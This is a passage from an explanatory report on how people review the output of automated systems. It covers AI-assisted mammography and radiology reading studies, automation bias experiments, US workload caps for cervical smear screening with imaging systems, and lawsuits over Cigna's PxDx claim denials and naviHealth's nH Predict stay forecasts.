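| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (13 per 100,000) | 25 (23 per 100,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group questioned about one normal-tagged exam in 19, slightly more than in the control group, so overall they were not simply accepting the AI's tags. But they found cancer only about half as often as the control group did. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20.

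These numbers are too small to rule out chance, and they don't include the statistical correction. Radiologists who noticed something worrying may also have switched to their usual software, which would have moved some cancers into the control group. In 59% of exams in the AI group, one reader did not use the AI viewer. That reader may have raised many of the doubts and found some of the 20 cancers, so we can't tell from the table how much the 16-second readings contributed.

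Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged exams, which made up 56.7% of the study. Cancer detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, almost the same as the actual 17.6%. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower, instead of 2.5% lower.

In the AI group, reading the normal-tagged exams led to 20 cancer diagnoses and the recall of 1,885 women who were not diagnosed with cancer. That is 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer, compared with about six across the whole AI group. By the earlier formula, a missed cancer would have to be at least 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall for reading these exams to be worthwhile, even before counting the radiologists' time. Many people would consider that worthwhile, since a recall usually means a few anxious weeks and a missed cancer can be fatal. A programme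 might still do more good by spending the same hours on other exams.

We can't yet calculate what share of the cancers in exams tagged normal the radiologists caught, because nobody knows how many cancers both they and the software missed. If both missed five, the radiologists caught 80%, but if both missed 80, the radiologists caught only 20%. Follow-up will reveal some of the missed cancers as women develop symptoms or return for their next screening.

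### How a sorted list changes the reader

The scenario in which nobody reads the normal-tagged exams assumes that radiologists would read the others as they do now. That may be wrong, because cancer would be more than twice as common in the remaining exams. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a Swedish experiment in which radiologists became more willing to report something suspicious when cancers were more common.

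The experiment used old mammograms from 758 women. Half had been diagnosed with cancer within two years, and half had stayed healthy. Two radiologists read each exam and discussed the suspicious ones. Six weeks later they read all the exams again, this time with a commercial AI system that showed a suspicion score and marked possible cancers from the start.

The results need two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. With 379 women in each group, both are easy to see as numbers of patients:

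| Reading | Women with cancer recalled, out of 379 | Healthy women cleared, out of 379 | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) | Not measured |
| Experiment without AI | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) | 21 seconds |
| Experiment with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) | 13 seconds |

Without AI, the radiologists in the experiment recalled 75 more women with cancer than the original readers had, but also 118 more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancers were common in the list and unconsciously became more willing to recall women.

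AI support then moved their decisions in the opposite direction. They recalled 23 fewer women with cancer and 71 fewer healthy women. Relative to their results without AI, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28% and reading time fell by 38%. If missing a cancer is more than about three times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, the radiologists did better without AI on this set of exams.

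A system's developers largely make that choice when they set its threshold. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues set theirs to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. By itself, the system flagged 261 of the women with cancer and cleared 364 of the healthy women. The radiologists' decisions moved towards this balance. Individual readers withdrew 168 of their suspicions from the first session and added only six new ones. Of the withdrawn suspicions, 57 were about women with cancer. Readers were more likely to withdraw a suspicion wrongly when the signs were subtle.

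This result is compatible with the higher detection rate in PRAIM. The German safety net appeared only after radiologists had decided, and it could only prompt them to look for more cancers. In the Swedish study, radiologists saw the AI's score from the start, and it could also lead them to dismiss findings that would otherwise have led to a recall. The Swedish radiologists were reading the same images for the second time, so familiarity may account for some of the time saved.

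AI can speed up some readings but not others. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports how long 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital took to read 18,680 chest X-rays. The radiologists could see the AI's results for two months and worked without them for another two. When the AI found no abnormality, showing its result cut the average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When it found one, the average hardly changed, from 18.4 to 18.6 seconds.

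Even with the AI results hidden, the Korean radiologists took 5.3 seconds less to read images without an AI finding than images with one, probably because normal images are easier. Showing the results widened the gap to 7.8 seconds, so about two-thirds of it was present without them. The same cause probably explains part of the difference between 16 and 30 seconds in PRAIM, the German study, which had no measurements from radiologists working without AI.

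The Korean study didn't measure whether faster readings were less accurate. The overall time saving was a modest 1.5 seconds per image, or two and a half minutes per 100. Parikh and Lexa cite a review of AI in medical imaging that found no clear overall time saving when it pooled comparable studies. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that 75% of British radiology departments used AI in 2025, but that it was not yet reducing radiologists' workload overall.

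### When the AI is wrong

If the software misses a cancer and tags the scan as normal, a radiologist may look at it less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI's results, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary screening.

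*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the experiment mentioned earlier as evidence of automation bias among very experienced radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

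| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers chose the suggestions, which participants believed came from a new AI product. As in the other laboratory experiments, the suggestions were wrong unusually often and no patient could be harmed, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate how often its own radiologists will follow bad advice. Some of the gap is also due to correct suggestions helping participants.

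An experiment with real software found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine doctors look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, half of which included a false alarm from a commercial AI system. The three least experienced doctors were certain that there was no aneurysm at the false-alarm sites in 19 of 30 judgements without the AI's markings, but in only seven with them. The three most experienced doctors were certain in 19 of 30 both times.

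The AI still helped the least experienced doctors find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. All three experience groups also read faster with it, by 30 to 64 seconds per scan on average. Each group had only three doctors, too few to establish that experts are immune to false alarms. Experts might also act on alarms they recognise as false, since two participants said they would feel obliged to order further tests after an AI alert they doubted, to avoid possible legal trouble.

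### One reading instead of two

The best evidence on AI triage comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave every exam a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in the images. One radiologist read the exams that scored from 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. Removing many second readings saved time and cut the total number of readings by 44%, without asking radiologists to hurry.

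*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Some were missed at screening, and others grew quickly afterwards. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.76. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the case counts as 82 and 93.

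The trial therefore met its goal of showing that interval cancers were not substantially more common with AI. It didn't show that they were less common, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, which implies that screening found about 338 of 420 known cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

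AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been found within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, and treating those early could save lives, while others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

MASAI gives good evidence that a programme can remove many human checks without making screening worse. It doesn't show how well the remaining radiologist corrects the software's mistakes, because the trial measured radiologists and software together. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI both in place of one of the two radiologists and by itself. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists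 did (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

### Editing a report that AI has drafted

Some newer systems write a draft report for the radiologist to edit, which can save much more time than a tag. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from November 2026, describes a study in which drafts cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Radiologists also became better at spotting several problems. For instance, their sensitivity for a widened area in the middle of the chest, which can indicate a damaged artery, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the company that developed the AI.

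Results for more complex scans are similar, but the evidence is more limited. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (2026), a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience needed 42.9 minutes to report 30 cases without AI and 27.9 minutes with it.

AI drafts also appear to help less experienced doctors. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a prospective study from 2026, compared junior radiologists who edited AI drafts with those who wrote their own reports. The reports based on AI drafts averaged 4.36 for quality, and the others averaged 4.12. As a second check, a senior radiologist revised and approved the reports before doctors used them.

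AI drafts can be nearly as good as radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), another review, describes an evaluation of chest X-ray reports in which experts found 70.5% of AI drafts and 73.3% of radiologists' reports acceptable. They judged that 18.5% of the AI drafts and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports missed something.

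A finding missing from an AI-drafted report may be especially hard to catch, because the text contains nothing to correct. The radiologist has to search the image as if there were no draft, which uses up much of the time the draft was meant to save. Higher average accuracy doesn't show that radiologists do this, because a draft can help them notice findings they would have missed while also leading them to repeat some of its omissions. Researchers would need to report how often radiologists correct incorrect drafts to separate the two effects.

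The Royal College of Radiologists found that 11% of radiology departments in Britain used AI to draft reports in 2025. Only 24% of those departments said it reduced their workload, though that was a higher share than for any other use of AI in radiology.

If drafts do save time, employers may expect radiologists to read more scans. A radiologist could read 105 chest X-rays an hour at 34.2 seconds each, or 182 at 19.8 seconds each. If a hospital set its quota at 182, the average rate with drafts, radiologists would have to make up any extra time they spent searching for something a draft had left out.

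## Cervical smear screening, where the law caps daily volume

US law limits how many cervical smears one person may examine in a day. A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. A cytotechnologist, a specialist trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines the sample on a glass slide for early signs of cancer. In many laboratories, a machine first selects which parts of the slide to show the cytotechnologist.

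### Twenty-two fields

The ThinPrep Imaging System scans each slide, measures features such as the size and staining of the cells' nuclei, and picks 22 small areas, called fields of view. As Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) explain in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative if all 22 fields look normal. Otherwise, the cytotechnologist must examine the whole slide. A rival system, FocalPoint, picks ten fields.

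This arrangement can miss a lesion in two ways. The machine may leave the abnormal cells out of the fields it selects, and then only someone who looks beyond those fields can catch the error. Or the machine may include the cells and the cytotechnologist may not recognise them. The second error may be more common, since Elsheikh and colleagues cite a study in which most of the missed cases had abnormal cells in at least one selected field.

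### One hundred slides, counted in halves

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on cut-price "Pap mills" that gave their staff an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) describes how this reporting helped lead to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which Congress passed in 1988. Before then, some cytotechnologists were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day, with no machine to help them.

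The resulting federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, lets one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, even if they work for several laboratories. Anyone who screens for less than eight hours gets a proportionally lower limit, such as 50 slides for four hours, which works out to at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months.

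The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep imaging system in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, but laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count a slide that also needed a full examination. In 2010 the FDA decided that a slide viewed only in the fields the machine selects counts as half, a slide examined in full without the machine counts as one, and a slide that gets both counts as one and a half. The daily total can't exceed 100.

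If m is the share of imaged slides that also need a full examination, each slide counts as 0.5 + m on average, so:

maximum slides per day = 100 / (0.5 + m)

| Share of slides also examined in full | Most slides allowed in eight hours |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 10% | 166 |
| 20% | 142 |
| 30% | 125 |

A suspicious slide therefore uses three times as much of the allowance as a normal-looking one. This is fairer to careful reviewers than the Indian content moderators' quota, which counted every post equally.

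### Three cytotechnologists speed up

Elsheikh and colleagues tested how fast people could work with the ThinPrep system before their accuracy suffered. They chose three cytotechnologists at a laboratory in Indianapolis, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, and freed them from all other duties for eight weeks. In the first phase, the three worked at their usual speed. In the second, they worked as fast as they felt was safe, and in the third, they tried to do about 15% more. Other staff rescreened all 9,667 slides.

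| Phase | Slides per day | Minutes per slide | Also examined in full | Called abnormal | Daily total by the legal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 88 | 5.0 | 25% | 10.4% | 66 |
| As fast as felt safe | 103 | 4.3 | 22% | 9.2% | 74 |
| 15% faster still | 118 | 3.7 | 20% | 8.6% | 83 |

The last column applies the 2010 counting rule to the study's averages. In the third phase, the cytotechnologists screened for 6.7 hours a day. The federal limit for that time is about 84 slides, and their average pace was just within it.

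The fall in abnormal findings is less certain than the paper suggests, because its figures for the third phase conflict. The results for the three individuals add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, which matches the 8.6% in the table. The combined results list 300 abnormal slides and a rate of 8.3%, although 300 out of 3,107 would be 9.7%. The fall from 10.4% is unlikely to be due to chance if 267 is right (p is about 0.02), but it easily could be if 300 is right (p is about 0.3).

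Rescreening found 11 missed abnormalities in the first phase (3.8% of abnormal cases) and 21 in the third (7.0%; p = 0.08). The cytotechnologists found 24 high-grade lesions, the kind most likely to become cancer, in each of these phases. Elsheikh and colleagues suspect that a larger study would show a decline.

Most of the lost findings were "atypical" cells, an ambiguous category. As the cytotechnologists worked faster, the share of reported atypical findings that came from women with high-risk HPV, the virus behind nearly all cervical cancers, rose from 48% to about 58%. This suggests that they began to require stronger evidence before reporting a finding. It is somewhat reassuring that they mainly stopped reporting the cases that mattered less. By the printed counts, they reported HPV-positive atypical cells on 3.2% of slides at their usual speed and 3.3% at the fastest.

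The evidence for how they sped up is better. Under pressure they stopped glancing outside the edges of the 22 fields, a habit their laboratory encouraged and their main chance of noticing what the machine had left out. They also ignored subtle changes that would normally have prompted a full examination, and stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

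Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, describes a second experiment with the same design, in which three cytotechnologists used FocalPoint. As they went from 77 to 114 slides a day, the share of slides they examined in full fell from 38% to 19%, and the share they called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%, a larger and clearer decline than in the first experiment. The two experiments involved only six people, and neither had a comparison group that kept to its usual pace.

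### A recommended average of 70

In September 2011, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's cytotechnologists average no more than 70 slides a day by the legal count. If 20% of slides get a full examination, that allows 100 slides a day, because those 20 count as one and a half slides each and the other 80 count as half. Elsheikh (2015), who chaired the task force, explains that the limit applies to the laboratory's average, so a fast and accurate individual could exceed it.

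The task force also recommended limiting screening to seven hours a day, with compulsory breaks, and fully examining at least 15% of slides or twice the abnormal rate, whichever is greater. The minimum matters because skipping full examinations is an easy way to speed up.

Besides the two experiments, the task force relied on a review of earlier research. At 60 to 103 slides a day, counting each slide as one, people found more high-grade lesions with the ThinPrep system than without it. This advantage disappeared above 103 slides a day.

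The task force also objected to how the FDA arrived at 200. In the manufacturer's trial, the highest average rate, 230 slides a day, came from a cytotechnologist who screened for only 4.2 hours a day. The manufacturer had scaled the figure up to eight hours without allowing for fatigue or breaks. At the trial laboratory where people screened for nearly the whole day, the average was 109.

A limit of 200 slides a day also leaves very little time at the microscope. An eight-hour day allows 144 seconds per slide. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide takes 48 of those seconds and computer work takes 43, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each. At 100 slides a day, each field gets nearly nine seconds. The German radiologists who spent 16 seconds on a mammogram, by contrast, chose their own pace.

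Several professional societies endorsed the recommendations. Gill (2012), a consultant who commented on the limits in *Automated Cytology Workload*, thought that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the number would not be enough.

### When the maximum becomes the target

Under the federal rule, as Roberson (2012) quotes it, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", so employers may not turn the limit into a quota. The FDA repeated this warning in 2010. Some laboratories instead encourage staff to meet individual "expectations", which Elsheikh says are not usually considered illegal because they don't require a minimum number of slides each day.

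The Indianapolis experiment shows that this distinction may mean little to cytotechnologists. The researchers told them that their goals were not quotas, but the cytotechnologists treated the goals as quotas anyway, and two used timers to keep pace. The goals also counted every slide equally, so a full examination took longer but earned no extra credit. A goal based on the legal count would at least have given credit for that work.

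It is less clear how many laboratories push people towards the legal maximum. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who served on the task force, told Paxton that the limit was in danger of becoming "something to shoot for". She had heard rumours of employers who made staff stay until they had finished 200 slides, but knew of none who did.

In a survey of 31 laboratories that Elsheikh describes, all the hospital laboratories averaged under 100 slides a day, with each slide counted as one. Among the others, 42% averaged more than 100 but none averaged more than 140, so most were well below 200. But the survey covered only about 5% of cytotechnologists and included few large commercial laboratories, which probably have the strongest incentive to increase volume.

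The personal limits seem to do little. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had theirs set at the maximum of 100. One reason may be that supervisors lack the evidence to justify a lower limit. Laboratories recheck 10% of the slides that cytotechnologists call negative. At the miss rates in the Indianapolis experiment, rechecking 1,000 slides from roughly five months of one person's work would turn up about four misses at the usual speed and seven at the fastest, a difference that a supervisor couldn't distinguish from chance.

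Enforcement had gaps too. Bredt told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch someone exceeding the limit. The laboratories' forms showed whether anyone had passed 100 slides, but someone had to calculate by hand whether a person who screened for five hours had passed the lower limit of 62. When inspectors found a breach, the laboratory had to rescreen every slide that person had examined that day.

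Moriarty believed the cap had helped improve screening since 1988, even though the original number had no scientific basis. That is plausible, given the quotas the cap replaced. But the law also brought in rechecks and other safeguards, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the cap.

### AI review at half a slide each

In January 2024 the FDA authorised the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which replaces the microscope with a screen. Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm* (2024) reproduces the agency's decision summary. A slide may hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells. The AI picks out single cells and clusters and displays 30 of them in a gallery of five rows, with up to 30 more available. The cytotechnologist must look through the whole gallery and can also move around the full slide image.

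The manufacturer's instructions, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), keep the federal limit of 100 slides a day but count each digital review as half a slide, which allows 200 cases a day. A full examination of the glass slide counts as an additional full slide, but the cytotechnologist needs it only if the diagnosis is still uncertain after the digital review. The older system required this examination for any abnormal field.

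This difference can raise the limit without a change in the law. A laboratory that fully examined 20% of its slides under the older system could screen at most 142 slides per person per day. If it needs the microscope for only 2% of Genius cases, the limit rises to 192.

Hologic supports the half-slide count with a study of 12 cytotechnologists, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. The study found no clear link between speed and accuracy, but it compared different people, and the faster ones may have been more skilled. Unlike the Indianapolis experiment, it can't show what happens when an employer asks the same person to hurry. About 36% of the study's slides were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, and people miss a larger share of abnormalities when they are rare.

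The AI itself seems to help. In Hologic's trial, reviewers using Genius identified 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers, compared with 74.0% without a machine. They also raised more false alarms, with specificity falling from 97.2% to 94.8%.

In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025), cytotechnologists averaged 65 seconds per case with Genius and 133 with the ThinPrep system. At 65 seconds each, 200 cases would take 3.6 hours. The cap allows 25 cases an hour, so it could limit someone who kept up that speed all day.

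The same laboratory, in Dallas, adopted Genius for routine work in August 2024. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average then rose from 74.5 to 94.7 cases per cytotechnologist per day. Of the eight people followed individually, six averaged more than 100 afterwards. The busiest averaged 122.5, which is about 61 by the legal count if none needed the microscope, still well below the maximum.

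Its share of abnormal results rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, while the share in Indianapolis fell. Weatherhead and colleagues didn't check the results against biopsies, so some of the increase may be false alarms. Employees of the manufacturer co-wrote both Dallas studies.

New York's limit has been 80 cervical slides a day, which is stricter than the federal one. A laboratory director can raise it to 96 for a cytotechnologist with a good record, including when they use an imaging system. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the general limit to 100 and removing this exception. Directors would still have to set personal limits, but a cytotechnologist would no longer need a good record and special approval to go above 80.

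## Health insurance reviews at Cigna and naviHealth

In many American states, a health insurer may deny a claim on medical grounds only after a doctor has reviewed it. Lawsuits against two large insurers depend on whether such reviews were real. At Cigna, doctors reportedly approved denials in batches, spending little more than a second on each. At naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for insurers, staff followed patients throughout their stays, but a target discouraged them from departing from a computer's forecast.

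### How PxDx denies a claim

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated it with The Capitol Forum in 2023 and reported that Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. Software compares claims with this list. If the procedure and the diagnosis match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

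Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

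Only someone who looked at van Terheyden's medical record could have caught this mistake. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors saw no patient records when they signed PxDx denials. A reviewer who sees only the codes the software used can catch very little that it missed, however long they look. The first appeal shows that a doctor who consults the records can still make the wrong decision.

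PxDx made it worthwhile to deny small claims. In an ordinary review, a nurse screens the claim and a doctor examines it. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than the cost of an ordinary review, so Cigna would save money only if the doctor's check cost almost nothing.

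### One hundred hours

According to internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through the PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Together, the doctors spent about 100 hours on these denials, less than a third of the roughly 340 hours one full-time doctor works in two months.

| Time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
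|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds (reported average) | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 19 seconds (the Indian moderators' time per post) | 1,600 hours | 5 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 15 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 74 |

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, and the table's figures for five-minute reviews suggest he was right.

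A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once, or 0.2 seconds each. The reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim therefore doesn't mean that a doctor glanced at each claim for that long. Even at that average, a batch of 50 would take only a minute, which is too short to read 50 claims.

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. ProPublica doesn't report a required minimum, so this may not have been a quota. But a tool that lets a doctor approve 50 denials with one click can make reviews just as hasty without a quota.

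The figures count only denials, not all the claims that the software sent to doctors, so nobody can use them to calculate how often doctors overrode the software.

### Cigna's account

Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna gives its fullest explanation in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions. It says it designed PxDx to speed up payment for covered services. According to Cigna, when a claim doesn't meet its coverage policy, a medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information, and approves the denial if they agree.

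In the same document, Cigna calls the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but doesn't give another. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx compares a claim with a list, and a doctor can rubber-stamp the result of that simple operation as easily as the result of a complicated one.

A better argument is that many of these denials may have been correct. Cigna points out that, according to ProPublica's article, PxDx let it cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. If a policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis and the diagnosis code is right, a doctor who spent an hour on the claim would also deny it. The review adds nothing in such cases, but that doesn't hurt the patient. Cigna also notes that PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so a denial leaves the patient with a bill but doesn't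 stop the care.

How much harm the system did depends on how often the list was wrong for a particular patient or a doctor's office entered the wrong code. If this happened in only 1% of denials, 3,000 people had claims wrongly denied in those two months. Reviewers might have caught these errors if they had opened the files.

### The Kisting-Leung case

Six people sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. They argued that Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but had used PxDx to decide instead. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

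Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, also lost the right to challenge PxDx because Cigna gave evidence that it had not used PxDx on their claims, and they offered nothing to contradict it.

The other plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefit plans. Cigna replied that its medical directors made the decisions because they used the system. Drozd rejected this reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

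Drozd also let a claim under California law continue. The state allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request and so could not even oversee the algorithm. A judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

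By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Both sides asked the court to set a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' class-certification brief, in which they argue that they should be allowed to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Cigna would respond in January 2027. The schedule then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027. The parties are sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit, Snyder, in Connecticut.

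### A forecast with a 1% margin

naviHealth manages the care that patients receive after leaving hospital. Its clients include UnitedHealthcare, which belongs to the same parent company, UnitedHealth Group. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, uses data on past patients to forecast, among other things, how long someone will need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation. Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, notes that the company renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024.

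STAT, a health news site, obtained internal documents about how closely staff had to follow the forecasts. In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast length, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1%, according to a news report republished by the AI Incident Database. STAT writes in *Denied by AI*, its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, that employees who did not comply risked dismissal. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the company disciplined and fired people who deviated from the forecasts.

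If the forecast is 16.6 days, a 1% margin is about four hours either way and a 3% margin is about 12 hours. If the insurer pays for whole days, a 17-day stay is 2.4% too long and a 16-day stay is 3.6% too short. The 17-day stay would meet the 2022 target of 3%, but neither stay would meet the 2023 target of 1%.

Case managers therefore often couldn't have met a 1% target for each patient, which suggests that naviHealth applied the target to an average. STAT also calls it an "overall" target, which could mean an average across one employee's patients or across a larger group.

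An average gives staff only a little freedom. If a case manager has 20 patients, each with a forecast of 16.6 days, the forecasts add up to 332 days, and the 1% margin is 3.3 days for the whole group. If one patient needs an extra week, the case manager has to cut a total of nearly four days from the other 19 patients' stays.

Chance alone would also make the target hard to meet. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but patients' needs vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). If everyone stayed as long as they needed, the average for 20 patients would be within 1% of the forecast only 7% of the time. If naviHealth penalised only stays that were too long, the case manager would still fail 46% of the time.

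### Why more time would not help

An agreement target gives reviewers a reason not to correct errors they find. Suppose a case manager spends a whole day with the patient whose forecast is 16.6 days and concludes that the patient needs 24, which is 45% more. Another day of assessment might make the case manager more certain, but the extra days would count just as much against the target, so the safest way to meet it is to leave the forecast unchanged.

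A company has some reason to compare stays with forecasts, because some patients stay longer than they need to. A case manager whose patients regularly stay twice as long as expected may be approving everything. The company could find that case manager with a much wider margin, especially if a supervisor reviewed the cases before deciding whether anything was wrong.

A tight target can also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. If staff end stays close to the forecast date, patients will stay for about as long as the software expected, and anyone who tests the software against those records will conclude that it works well. To find the errors, they would need a measure the target doesn't control, such as how many patients soon returned to hospital.

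### Who ends the coverage

The company has consistently said that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. naviHealth told Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters who investigated it, that the software is a guide that helps families and caregivers plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a more detailed account.

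A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's stay and can approve more days but not deny them. A coordinator who can't determine that the care is still medically necessary refers the case to a medical director. Only this doctor can end coverage, and does so by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to prepare for discharge and to help choose the date of the next review. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators handling continuing stays and about 122 medical directors.

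If this works as UnitedHealth Group describes, it is a better safeguard than Cigna's batch approval, because two people have to act before a patient loses coverage. The company also says the medical directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

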